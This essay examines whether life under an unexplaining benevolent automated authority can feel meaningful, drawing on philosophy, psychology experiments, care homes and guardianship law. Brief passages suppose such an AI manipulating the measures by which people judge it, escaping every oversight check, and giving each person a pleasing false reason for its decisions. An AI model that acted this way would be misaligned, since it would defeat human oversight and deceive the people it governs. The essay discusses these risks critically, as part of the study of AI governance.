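Markets make a better comparison than storms, because they consist of human choices and still have no single purpose. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Vredenburgh, citing Hayek, says that prices combine information from many people, and that others can act on it without understanding what determined the price. Hayek later distinguished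 an order that somebody makes for a purpose from one that grows out of many people's separate plans. The second kind has no aim of its own, and it lets people who disagree about almost everything pursue their own ends under common rules.

Hayek gives us good reason to doubt that people need a common aim. If the other city's rents had risen until the nurse couldn't afford to move, there would have been no hidden plan for her to discover, and she could still have found her life meaningful. But his argument is a poor defence of the authority. From a high rent, she can learn what moving will cost and decide for herself whether it is worth giving up holidays for. When the authority refuses, it uses its own knowledge in place of hers. Hayek's order also depends on rules that people know in advance. Unlike his order, the authority's has an aim by definition, so there is an answer when she asks what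 it is for.

Markets may also be less harmless than the objection assumes. Vredenburgh mentions the Marxist view that workers under capitalism appear to receive the full value of their labour when their employers are in fact exploiting them. Even someone who rejects this view can agree that an economy can be hard to understand, and that this may alienate the people who work in it. If so, the comparison supports explaining markets better rather than excusing the authority for not explaining itself.

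The usual objection to comparing the authority with a storm is that a storm cannot answer, whereas an agent who could answer and doesn't is snubbing the person who asks. Elanor Taylor's work gives a reason to doubt this objection. She says that to ask for reasons is to treat something as a rational being like oneself, and in a passage quoted on downes.ca, she compares asking automated systems for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. If she is right about the authority, its silence is no more insulting than the weather's. The nurse could still complain to the people who built it or keep it running, since they can answer. She would have no one to complain to only if the machine had no reasons and those people were all gone.

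If the authority does act on reasons, it is choosing to withhold them from her. This can hurt even when nothing else goes wrong, but as with Baier's objection and the insult in paternalism, disrespect need not make her life less meaningful. Nor is silence always disrespectful. Perhaps the authority refused the transfer because a colleague on her ward is seriously ill and has told nobody. It couldn't explain this without betraying him, but it could tell her that its reason concerned someone else's private affairs, so that she would know why it wasn't explaining.

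The more practical difference is that nature doesn't change when people learn how it works. Farmers can learn when the last frost usually comes, and knowing this doesn't change when it comes. An authority like Asimov's Machines would adjust. If the nurse worked out that the authority favoured applicants with families in the other city, and applicants began to invent relatives there, it would presumably stop counting relatives. People have coped with unexplained natural events by learning their patterns, but an authority that doesn't explain itself can change its patterns whenever someone learns them.

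### Aims that nobody could understand

The discussion so far has assumed that the authority could explain itself. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a ruler so much more capable than people that it could not explain itself to them. He argues that theories of legitimate government all rest on the unstated assumption that the rulers and the ruled have roughly similar minds.

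Rost separates opacity from incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people lack access to its reasoning or the tools to interpret it. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether offenders will reoffend, is a simple statistical model, but it is opaque because its developer claims it as a trade secret. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with full access and unlimited effort, because it involves thoughts that no human mind can have. A judge's two-hundred-page opinion may be hard to read, but it is comprehensible because a diligent citizen can get through it.

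Rost tests an imaginary superintelligent authority that has limited powers, tries to carry out its mandate and must seek renewal at regular intervals. It fails four of his six tests for reasons that technical progress would not remove. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, the tendency of its powers to spread and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two concern public justification and domination, and Rost thinks they call for new political theory.

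The usual safeguards would also fail together. A legislature may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but it can see whether inflation is on target and can replace the governor. If one check is weak, the others still work. Under a vastly more capable ruler, every check depends on people's ability to judge how well the ruler is doing, which they have lost. Rost argues that people might be unable to apply even Raz's test, which is only whether they follow their own reasons better by obeying, because such a ruler might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also foresee and influence the measures by which people judged it.

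Rost admits that his tests come from democratic theory, which may make a bad result for such a ruler inevitable. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to a ruler unlike any of these. He also replies, more convincingly, that if a ruler beyond our understanding fails the test of public justification, we can ask whether the ruler is at fault or the theory has reached its limits.

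I think Rost is too quick to infer that a ruler whose reasoning humans can't follow also can't justify its decisions to them. He expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case, because such a ruler would owe its advantage to thinking that humans can't do. But people can often check an answer they could never have found. No human could search every possible rota for four hundred hospitals, but once the authority has produced one, the nurse can see that it covers every shift and test whether a swap she has in mind would leave a ward short. She can follow the justification even though she couldn't have done the search. The difficulty Rost describes arises in full only where humans can't understand the reasons themselves or the aim they serve.

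Philosophers of religion have asked whether it would be bad for us to live under a being we could never completely understand. Lougheed discusses an argument that it would. If such a God exists, people can never completely understand reality, and if complete understanding is a great good, God's existence deprives us of it. One can make the same argument about the authority. If nobody can comprehend a country's government, there is at least one important thing in it that its inhabitants will never understand.

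The argument faces three objections. First, Penner's reply applies again, since people could not understand everything in any case. Second, even if they could, it isn't clear that they would be better off. Third, the understanding that would really benefit a person is of what matters most to her, and God could give her that while remaining a mystery in other respects.

The point about impossibility is less comforting when the ruler is a machine, because people chose to build the authority, whereas nobody chose to live in a universe too large to understand. Before it was built, a patient citizen could at least in principle have found out how her country was run. However, the authority might discover and explain a good deal about disease, and a nurse might gladly accept not knowing how she is governed in exchange for that knowledge.

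The point about what matters most carries over better, but it requires the authority to tell people how its aim will affect the things they care about. The nurse can live without fully understanding an aim that no human could grasp, but she can't so easily do without knowing whether it includes her patients' recovery, whether it will ever require her to harm them, and whether it leaves her free to go on with the work she loves. A person who can't follow a trade treaty can still understand that it will close the factory where she works. Likewise, the authority could tell people about these effects even if its aim were incomprehensible to them.

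## Experiments on control, reasons and the sense of meaning

Philosophical argument can help us see what the nurse loses when nobody gives her a reason, but we need evidence to know whether she would feel the loss. Psychologists have studied parts of this question by giving people reasons for boring tasks or withholding them, reminding people how little they control, and asking believers and unbelievers whether their lives have a purpose. Some of these studies measured the sense of meaning, while others measured motivation, mood or fairness, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

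### Coherence, purpose and significance

Martela and Steger's *The three meanings of meaning in life* divides the sense of meaning into coherence, purpose and significance. A person has coherence if her life makes sense to her, purpose if she has aims and a direction, and significance if she feels that her life has value in itself and is worth living.

The authority's silence could affect each of these differently. An unexplained refusal leaves the nurse unable to make sense of what happened. If the authority won't say how long she must stay, she will have trouble setting goals. If it never answers her, she may come to feel that she doesn't matter. She could also lose one and keep the others. For instance, she might have no idea why she is in this town but know exactly what she wants to do there.

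*Meaning Is About Mattering* (Costin and Vignoles, 2020) used separate questions to measure coherence, purpose, mattering and people's overall judgement that their lives are meaningful. Mattering, which is close to what Martela and Steger call significance, was consistently the strongest precursor of the overall judgement, according to *Meaning In Life Scientific Measures* (2024), a guide from the International Positive Psychology Association. If that is right, silence would do most harm where people take it as a sign that they don't matter, and less where it only puzzles them. A short letter acknowledging the nurse's disappointment might then do more for her sense of meaning than a long account of the staffing model. This is a guess, since the studies were not about refusals.

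### What a questionnaire can show

Steger, Frazier and colleagues (2006), in *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, introduced a widely used measure with ten statements, which people rate from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). Five concern the presence of meaning and five the search for it. EMERGE's *Meaning in Life Questionnaire (MLQ)*, a page in an online collection of survey measures, lists the statements. The presence statements include "I understand my life's meaning", "I have discovered a satisfying life purpose" and "My life has no clear purpose", the last of which is scored in reverse. The search statements include "I am always looking to find my life's purpose". A person's presence score is the sum of the five presence ratings and ranges from 5 to 35.

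In three studies, Steger and colleagues found evidence that people's answers were consistent with one another and stable over time. The questionnaire therefore seems to be a fairly good measure of what people think about their own lives, but it can't show whether they are right. Steger and colleagues tell respondents that the questions are very subjective and have no right or wrong answers, but objectivists and Wolf would say that some answers are wrong. Taylor's Sisyphus, for example, could honestly score 35 because the gods had drugged him.

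The score also leaves out some of what people feel. Three of the five statements about presence mention purpose, and none is directly about whether the person matters. A nurse who felt that she counted for nothing might still score well because she had clear goals. Her answers might also depend on whose purpose she thought the questionnaire meant. She might rate "My life has a clear sense of purpose" 6 if she had her own plans in mind, but 2 if she was thinking of why the authority had put her there. Martela and Steger (2023), in *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning*, used a scale that measures the three parts separately, which would avoid the first problem but not necessarily the second.

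Laura King and colleagues found in 2006 that people in a good mood rate their lives as more meaningful. An authority that kept everyone cheerful could therefore raise these ratings without giving anyone a project, a friend or an explanation. To rule this out, researchers have to measure mood as well.

High scores under the authority would also be unremarkable in themselves. *Beyond the Search for Meaning*, a review of this research, describes the experience of meaning as surprisingly common and rooted in everyday circumstances. If most of the nurse's colleagues said their lives were meaningful, we would have to compare their answers with those of similar nurses in a country where they chose their own postings.

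### Autonomy as a feeling

Much of the research on reasons and choices comes from self-determination theory, which Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) describe as a broad theory of motivation, personality development and well-being. Its central claim is that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective at what they do) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people).

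These psychologists use "autonomy" to mean a feeling of acting willingly, whereas autonomy in Raz's sense requires an adequate range of options and freedom from coercion. A nurse given no choice of city would still have the feeling if she wholeheartedly agreed with her posting, while one who could live anywhere would lack it if she moved only to please her mother.

*Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* (Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues, 2018) explains how people can come to do willingly what others require of them. Suppose the authority puts the nurse on night shifts. She may work them only to keep her job (external regulation), because she would feel guilty if she didn't (introjected regulation), because she sees that patients need someone at night and cares about that (identified regulation), or because doing so fits her whole idea of who she wants to be (integrated regulation).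 Psychologists call movement from the first of these reasons towards the last *internalisation*. She may also enjoy the quiet, which is intrinsic motivation and needs no internalising.

The "personal meaning" in that paper's title refers to how relevant a task is to the person doing it. People can find a task relevant without finding their lives meaningful, and vice versa. Still, identified regulation resembles Wolf's requirement that the nurse care about what her work is for.

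People who feel more autonomous tend to be in a better mood. *Summary of Meta-Analyses Included*, a table of results from research on self-determination theory, lists a 2021 meta-analysis by Stanley and colleagues that pooled 16 results from 7,335 people. The correlation between satisfaction of the need for autonomy and positive mood was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For competence it was 0.45, and for relatedness 0.39. A nurse who is good at her job and has close friends would have two of these three needs met. But these are correlations with mood, and cheerful people may be more inclined to say that they feel free.

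Experiments on choice give better evidence of cause and effect. *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined 41 studies in which some people had a choice and others did not. Choice raised intrinsic motivation by 0.30 standard deviations, effort by 0.22 and later learning by 0.10, a very small effect.

Unexpectedly, choices irrelevant to the task, such as which colour of pen to use, raised intrinsic motivation more than choices between activities did. An authority might therefore motivate nurses more by letting them choose their uniforms than by letting them choose which city to work in. Raz's man in the pit has choices of about the same importance as choosing a uniform, and they don't make him the author of his life. So a rise in motivation is poor evidence that people have gained anything that would make their lives more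 meaningful.

### Giving a reason for a dull task

The classic experiment on reasons is by Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*. University students did a boring task, pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen. The experimenters varied whether they gave a reason for the task, whether they acknowledged that it might be dull, and whether they invited the students to take part instead of telling them that they must. They then left the students alone for a while, free to continue or stop.

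Students who received more of these three things felt they had more choice, valued the task more, and kept at it longer when they could have stopped. Some students who received little or none of this also carried on, but their persistence was unrelated to how much they enjoyed or valued the task. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest that these students had merely introjected the reason, like someone who keeps working out of guilt.

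This second result shows the risk of judging people's motives by their behaviour. A nurse may stay late every evening because she believes in the work or because she feels she ought to, and an authority that counted only her hours could not tell which.

The first result concerns how many of the three things students got, so it doesn't show the effect of a reason by itself. Two of the three require no explanation, so the authority could provide them without giving its reasons.

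Later studies mostly kept the combination. Reeve and colleagues (2002) gave college students an uninteresting language-learning task. Those who received a reason, along with inviting language and acknowledgement of their feelings, found the task more relevant, felt more autonomous and tried harder. Savard and colleagues (2013) studied teenage girls with emotional and behavioural problems who were attending a tedious workshop on getting along with other people. Girls randomly assigned to receive a reason, some choice and empathy valued the workshop more, felt less frustrated and thought better of the instructor. These studies support the combination as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of giving a reason.

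Jang (2008) tested the effect of giving a reason on its own. She gave 136 undergraduates an uninteresting twenty-minute statistics lesson and told only some of them why it was worth learning. Those who were told were more engaged and understood the material better. The gap in engagement widened during the lesson because the other students lost interest sooner. The lesson was very short compared with three years on a ward, but the result suggests that a reason can do more than briefly raise engagement at the start.

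Steingut, Patall and Trimble (2017) pooled the experiments that compared giving a reason with giving none. *Summary of Meta-Analyses Included* lists their results as the difference between the groups in standard deviations (*d*), where a positive figure means that people who got a reason scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference (*d*) | Number of results | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on the task | 0.33 | 18 | 1,700 |
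| Feeling of autonomy | 0.40 | 4 | 320 |
| Autonomous motivation | 0.08 | 13 | 1,293 |
| Controlled motivation | 0.05 | 3 | 300 |
| Engagement | 0.20 | 18 | 1,686 |
| Performance | 0.16 | 27 | 2,005 |
| Feeling of competence | −0.19 | 7 | 502 |
| Feeling of relatedness | 0.11 | 4 | 182 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.33 means that the average person given a reason values the task more than about 63 per cent of the people not given one. This effect is modest and reasonably well supported. The effect on the feeling of autonomy is larger but comes from only 320 people. Autonomous motivation, which includes identified regulation, hardly changed, although the theory predicts that a good reason will increase it. People who got a reason felt slightly less competent, perhaps because hearing that the task was important gave them more cause to worry about doing it badly.

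The table's eight outcomes do not include the sense of meaning. The table therefore supports the claim that a reason would help the nurse see the point of staying on her ward, but not that she would find her life more meaningful. A change in how she regards one posting might be too small to affect her view of her whole life.

### Which reasons work

The weak result for autonomous motivation may come from averaging good reasons with bad ones. Vansteenkiste and colleagues argue that a reason helps people internalise a task only if it makes sense from their own point of view. A teacher who justifies a lesson by saying the curriculum requires it may leave pupils feeling more controlled than before. By the same reasoning, telling the nurse "regional targets require it" would do little to help her internalise the task, while "there would be one night nurse for thirty patients" might help a lot,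 because she already cares about the patients.

The best reason also varies from person to person. Canning and Harackiewicz found in 2015 that students with little confidence responded better to hearing how a subject mattered in daily life than to hearing how it would help their careers. An authority that knew its people well could use this to tailor its explanations. It could also give each person the most pleasing reason, whether or not it was the real one. People in these experiments only had to believe the reason they were given, so a well-meant lie would probably produce much the same results.

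People don't always need someone else to explain why a task is worth doing. Vansteenkiste and colleagues point out that students can often work this out for themselves. The nurse can likewise find her own reasons to care about her ward.

Parents' prohibitions are the closest parallel to a refusal. Adolescents who said that their parents gave sensible reasons for prohibitions and imposed them considerately were more likely to accept them. In a study that followed adolescents for a year, those who said this also came to identify more with the prohibitions and defied them less. But these findings are correlational, and parents may explain more to easygoing teenagers because they are pleasant to talk to.

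Even when people accept a reason, it may not make them happier. In an experiment by Burton and colleagues (2006), prompting students to think of their coursework as interesting raised their well-being, but prompting them to think of it as important did not. In the same series of studies, seeing work as important predicted better performance. A nurse who learns why she has to stay may therefore do her job better without enjoying her days any more. On Wolf's view, that would still have some value, since people can find work fulfilling even when it is often unpleasant.

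### Trees in season

If coherence is part of the sense of meaning, seeing order in the world might make people's lives feel more meaningful, even if the order has nothing to do with them. Samantha Heintzelman, Jason Trent and Laura King tested this in *Encounters with Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life* (2013).

In two of the four studies, adults looked at photographs of trees in different seasons. Those who saw the photographs in a pattern based on the seasons reported more meaning in life afterwards than those who saw them in random order. In the other two studies, people read groups of three words. Those who read words with a hidden link, such as "falling", "actor" and "dust", which can all go with "star", reported more meaning than those who read unrelated words. Differences in mood did not explain the effect of the words.

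Unlike the research on dull tasks, these experiments measured the sense of meaning itself. They do not clearly support the intelligibility view, on which meaning is whatever makes sense of a life, because nobody explained anything to the participants and a row of trees in the right order does not make sense of a life. The experiments concern regularity, which an authority could provide without giving reasons. If it published every rota on the first of the month and never changed one at short notice, the nurse's life might feel more coherent than it would under an authority that explained its decisions but kept changing them.

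The results also show that circumstances can easily shift what people say about their lives. People probably consult a passing feeling when they fill in the questionnaire, and the order of the photographs probably changed that feeling rather than how meaningful their lives were. All four studies came from one research group and measured what people reported shortly afterwards. Independent researchers would need to repeat them with large samples, and with patterns that last for months, before anyone could use them to predict life under an authority.

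### Losing control and believing in a controller

An authority that takes decisions away from people might win their support by doing so. This would follow from the theory of *compensatory control*, which holds that people want to believe events are under control. According to the theory, when people feel they have little control themselves, they make up for it by believing more in a powerful God or government.

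Aaron Kay and colleagues set out the theory in *God and the Government* (2008). In one experiment, some participants recalled a good event in their lives that they had not controlled, and others recalled one that they had. The first group then expressed more belief in a God who controls events, but not in a God described only as a creator. Another experiment showed a similar effect on people's defence of their political system. In survey data from 67 countries, people who felt less control over their lives tended to favour more government control.

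If the theory is correct, people's feelings about an authority are an unreliable way to judge it. The nurse might become more loyal after the refusal because it made her feel powerless. An authority could therefore be popular because it had taken so much power away from people.

Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, who included Kay, repeated the experiment about God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States in *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs* (2018). This was a registered replication, meaning other scientists reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. In both countries, people who recalled a lack of control did not believe more in a controlling God. The statistical analysis gave moderate to strong evidence that there was no effect.

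The researchers did find that Americans who generally felt less in control believed more in a controlling God, but they did not find this among the Dutch participants. The American result fits the theory, but it also fits the reverse explanation, that believing in a controlling God makes people feel less in control. The survey of 67 countries is also open to another explanation, since people with little control may want more from the government because they are poor and need its help.

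The replication therefore removes much of the support for the claim that loss of control makes people believe in a controller. The claim could still be true of people who have lived under an authority for years, because recalling one event for a few minutes is a weak substitute for that experience, and the replication tested belief in God, not support for a government. Neither study was about the sense of meaning, and someone who came to believe in a controller could find her life no more meaningful than before, or less meaningful.

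### A loving God and a sense of purpose

Religious believers are closer to the nurse's situation than participants in any short experiment, since they may spend their whole lives under what they take to be a benevolent authority. On average, they report more meaning in life. In a summary of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, Steger and colleagues note that presence scores are higher among people with more *intrinsic religiosity*, those for whom religion is an end in itself.

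People's sense of meaning also varies with what they believe about God. In *Images of a Loving God and Sense of Meaning in Life* (2013), Samuel Stroope, Scott Draper and Andrew Whitehead used a 2007 national survey of Americans and found that people who pictured God as more loving reported a stronger sense of meaning and purpose. In *Do People Who Believe in God Report More Meaning in Their Lives?* (2013), Stephen Cranney found that people who were sure God exists reported more purpose than unbelievers or believers who sometimes had doubts.

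The nurse resembles the doubters, although she is unsure whether the authority means well, not whether it exists. If certainty accounts for the difference, an authority that gave people no way to confirm its benevolence would give them little of the sense of purpose that confident believers have. But the difference may have other causes. Confident believers probably go to church more and have more friends there, and people who already feel that their lives have a purpose may find it easier to be sure of God.

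These surveys also do not separate believing that God has a plan from believing that one knows one's part in it. Unlike many religions, the authority doesn't tell people what it wants of them, so people living under it could be worse off than believers even if they trusted it completely. To find out, researchers would have to compare believers who think they know what God wants of them with believers who think God loves them but has told them nothing.

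In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared 132 countries using the Gallup World Poll, which had asked people whether they felt that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had meaning. Poor countries are also more religious, and this accounted for part of the difference, even after they allowed for education, birth rates and individualism.

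The comparison shows that satisfaction and the sense of meaning can move in opposite directions. An authority that ended poverty could not assume that people also felt their lives were meaningful, and a survey of satisfaction alone would not detect a lack of meaning. But the study does not show that poverty gives people meaning or that wealth removes it, since countries differ in far more ways than researchers can adjust for. A yes-or-no question also reveals little about how much meaning anyone feels. Some believers may answer yes because their religion teaches that every life has a purpose, whatever they feel about their own.

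### A refused holiday

In *What to Expect From Opening Up "Black Boxes"?* (2021), Nadine Schlicker and colleagues put 209 healthcare professionals in almost the same position as the nurse. They asked them to imagine that their holiday request had been turned down, either by a human or by an automated system. Some got no explanation, some read that the decision treated everybody equally, and others read that it took account of what each person had contributed or deserved.

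The participants thought a human treated them with more respect and gave them more say, but that the system was more consistent. They felt poorly informed when a human gave no explanation, and judged this unfair, but their ratings did not fall in the same way when the system gave none. Perhaps people don't expect a machine to explain itself, so they don't feel slighted when it doesn't. This would fit Elanor Taylor's comparison of asking a machine for reasons with asking a cloud why it rained.

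The participants' fairness ratings of one imaginary decision about a holiday do not show that silence from a machine is harmless. The nurse has to live with a real decision about her home, and she may judge it perfectly fair and still be unable to plan her life around it. People may also come to expect more from machines as they get used to systems that answer questions fluently all day.

An authority that governed postings could run a much better test. It could randomly choose half of the nurses whose transfers it refused, tell them the true reason, and treat the rest as it does now. A year later it could ask both groups about coherence, purpose, significance and mood. If explanations affected the sense of meaning as much as they affected the value people place on a dull task, about 145 nurses in each group would give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical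 standard. If the effect was only 0.1 standard deviations, which seems more likely for a judgement about a whole life, the test would need about 1,570 nurses in each group, and a national health service refuses enough transfers to supply them.

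## Evidence from care homes, legal guardianship and work managed by algorithms

No health service seems to have run that trial, but many people already live under decisions that others make for them. Care-home staff settle much of a resident's day, a guardian may decide where an adult lives, and software assigns drivers and couriers their next job. Staff and guardians are supposed to act for the person's good, and they can usually explain their decisions. The software's decisions often come without reasons, but they serve an employer's interests. None of these cases quite matches the nurse's, but researchers have followed some of the people involved for months or years, far longer than a laboratory task lasts.

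### The houseplant experiment

Like the automated authority this report considers, a care home exists for its residents' good and decides when many of them eat, bathe and go to bed. But residents know what the home is for and can ask staff for a reason. Most are also old and frail, so what helps or harms them may not affect a healthy adult in the same way.

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known experiment, *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. They suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide, and that giving them decisions might reverse this. They picked two floors with similar residents and drew lots to assign the treatments. On the fourth floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and each got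 a plant to look after. *Flipping Patients and Frames*, an article on relational medicine, notes that these residents could decide how to arrange their furniture, for example. On the second floor, she stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the staff watered the plants residents were given.

Residents of the fourth floor became more alert and active and reported greater well-being. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, shows that between a week before the talk and three weeks after it, average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The two changes differed by about half a point, which was statistically significant. The entry describes the measure as a single question about how happy people were in general, which did not cover whether their lives had meaning.

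Only 45 residents, about half of those in the study, gave these answers, and the residents in the worst condition may have been the least able to reply. Hall adds in *Hotels and houseplants* that the researchers assigned whole floors rather than individuals. One floor may have had more sunlight or kinder staff, and with only one floor in each group, no statistical test can separate the effect of the talk from the effect of differences between the floors.

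The fourth-floor residents also received a talk, some choices and a plant all at once, so any of these could have made the difference. Alternatively, what the administrator told the second-floor residents could have made them do worse. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes a similar experiment with 40 residents in Ohio, in which an administrator told one group that "your happiness is our responsibility". The researchers chose these words as a message of dependency, although a benevolent authority could use the same words as a kind statement of its aim.

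A smaller study, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, gave 14 residents a message about control and real chances to exercise it, while 14 others heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The first group felt more competent and thought more highly of themselves. These results agree with Langer and Rodin's, but a sample of 28 is too small to support firm conclusions.

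### Eighteen months later

Much of the fame of Langer and Rodin's experiment comes from a follow-up published in 1977. Eighteen months after the talks, residents on the fourth floor still had better ratings from nurses and better measures of health than those on the second floor. Seven of the 47 residents on the fourth floor had died (15 per cent), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second (30 per cent).

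A year later the journal printed a correction, which Hall quotes. The researchers had reported a *z*-score of 3.14 for the difference in deaths, but the correct figure was 1.73. A *z*-score measures how far a result is from the one expected if the treatment had no effect. Chance alone would produce a score at least as far from zero as 3.14 in about two of every thousand studies, and one at least as far as 1.73 in about eight of every hundred. The usual cutoff for statistical significance is five in a hundred. The correction called the result "only marginally significant" and advised more caution.

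The psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the study but only six of its correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, a column in the care-home trade publication McKnight's. Coyne also thinks that residents with plants or pets may do better because they change their habits, for instance by moving about more, in which case exercise might have helped them as much as responsibility did.

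Hall concludes that the treatment had no true effect on mortality, but a study with only twenty deaths could have detected only a very large effect, and there may have been a smaller one. Even a clear result on mortality would not answer the nurse's question, which is about meaning, because how long people live does not show how much meaning they find in their lives.

### Visits that stopped

Richard Schulz (1976) randomly assigned 40 elderly residents of an institution to four groups. Students visited three of the groups for about two months. The first group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. The second was told the times in advance but had no say in them. The third had visitors who came unannounced, and the fourth had no visitors.

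According to the summary in Herbst-Damm and Kulik (2005), residents whose visits were predictable or under their control were happier and healthier than those without visitors. Residents who only knew the visiting times did about as well as those who chose them, while unannounced visits seemed to do little good. With ten people in each group, a modest benefit from choosing could easily have gone undetected. But the result suggests that much of the benefit came from knowing when to expect a visit, which residents could do without controlling the schedule or being given a reason for it.

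Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) went back to the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits had ended. The residents who had gained most were declining, while the others were not. The benefits had not lasted, and losing the visits may have done harm.

Schulz and Hanusa suggested a reason their residents fared so differently from Langer and Rodin's. The administrator in Connecticut had encouraged people to see themselves as capable, which they could go on doing after the researchers left. Schulz's residents had benefited from scheduled visits by students, and the benefit ended when the students stopped coming. This explanation is plausible, though both studies were so small that chance may account for part of the difference.

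It also gives a practical reason to share Pettit's worry about living by permission. If the authority let nurses choose their own wards for a year as an experiment and then took the choice back, the nurses might end up worse off than if they had never had it. An authority that wanted to help people by giving them choices would need to let them keep those choices.

### Asking before the shower

Care homes have changed a good deal since the 1970s. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) discusses American homes that let residents decide when to get up and have breakfast, and reports that adverse health events fell after homes adopted more homelike buildings and routines. It also says that living in a nursing home makes people more dependent and shortens their lives. That effect is hard to establish because people usually move into a home when they can no longer manage on their own, and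 many would have declined wherever they lived.

Research on what residents feel is mostly correlational. Noortje Kloos and colleagues (2019) followed frail residents of Dutch nursing homes for several months and found that those who felt more autonomous were later more satisfied with life and less depressed. Feeling competent and feeling close to other people were also linked to these outcomes, but less strongly. Gørill Haugan (2014) asked 202 Norwegian residents without cognitive impairment about meaning in life. Those who felt that the nurses listened to them and took them seriously reported more of it. Attention from staff may give residents a sense that they matter, or residents who already find life meaningful may be easier to talk to.

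Well-meaning staff do not always respect a resident's choices. In the interview study *Nudging in the nursing home*, caregivers first said that residents had a right to refuse care. When asked about their successes, they mostly described getting residents to accept care they had refused. One woman always said no to a shower. A caregiver stopped asking, turned on the water and began with the woman's feet, and the woman said it was lovely.

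The caregiver was probably right that the woman would enjoy the warm water. But the method worked because the caregiver never asked her a question to which she would have said no. Another caregiver admitted that coaxing residents "might border on manipulation sometimes", but said the staff did it for the residents' sake. If the nurse's authority foresaw that she would come to like her ward, it may have reasoned the same way. Her later contentment, like the woman's pleasure in the water, would show that it had judged her feelings correctly, but not that she had agreed.

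### What a guardian may decide

A court appoints a guardian to make decisions for an adult it considers unable to make them herself, for example because of dementia, a brain injury or an intellectual disability. Laws differ, but a guardian with full powers can typically choose where the adult lives, consent to her medical treatment and manage her money. In some American states, the adult may also lose the right to vote or to marry. A court can instead limit the guardian's powers to certain matters, such as her savings.

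Guardianship is probably the closest thing in existing law to a benevolent authority over one adult. A guardian must act for his ward's benefit, though some guardians steal from their wards. His decisions hold whether or not she likes them. Unlike the automated authority, he answers to a court that can remove him, and she can ask him for his reasons. The law also justifies his power on the grounds that she cannot make such decisions herself, whereas the nurse is capable of choosing a city.

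Jenny Hatch, a young woman with Down's syndrome, worked in a thrift shop in Virginia and wanted to live with the friends who owned it. Under a temporary guardianship, she lived in group homes instead, cut off from the shop. In August 2013 a judge let her return to her friends and made them her guardians for one year, so that they could help her learn to make her own decisions. The group homes may well have kept her safe, but on Wolf's view they took away much of what gave her life meaning, because living there separated her from the people and work she loved.

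### Supported decision-making

Hatch's supporters wanted her to have help with decisions instead of a guardian. In *supported decision-making*, a person chooses helpers who explain her options in words she can follow, go with her to appointments and make sure others understand what she wants, but she makes the decisions herself. Guardianship is *substitute* decision-making, because someone else decides for her.

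Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gave this approach a basis in international law. It says that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others "in all aspects of life", and that states must give them access to the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted the article as requiring states to replace guardianship altogether. If nobody can find out what a person wants, even after a serious effort, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests.

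Not every state agrees. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they stated that they would keep substitute decisions in some circumstances. Ireland's current system, in force since 2023, offers several levels of help, ranging from an assistant, who explains information, to a representative, who makes decisions if a court finds that nothing less will work. Critics of the committee also point out that a person in a coma cannot make decisions even with help.

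The two models differ in whether they require a clear explanation. A helper has to make the options clear as part of the job, while a guardian who knows that a treatment is safe can arrange it without making himself understood, although good practice is to try.

But support can turn into control. Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell (2013), in *Supported Decision-Making*, warned that helpers might steer people without any court watching them. A man who always follows his sister's advice may be deciding for himself, or she may be deciding for him without a court knowing about her role, as it would if she were his guardian.

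### Whether guardianship makes lives worse

Kohn and her co-authors also found little evidence on the effectiveness of supported decision-making. Participants in an early Massachusetts pilot reportedly gained confidence and took pride in their decisions, but there were only nine of them and no comparison group.

Supporters often cite broader research on self-determination. Michael Wehmeyer and Michelle Schwartz (1997) followed 80 young people with learning or mild intellectual disabilities for a year after they left school. About 80 per cent of those with high self-determination scores had paid jobs, compared with about 43 per cent of those with low scores. This fits the view that practice in deciding helps people to manage their lives, but it could also be that young people with milder disabilities score higher and find jobs more easily.

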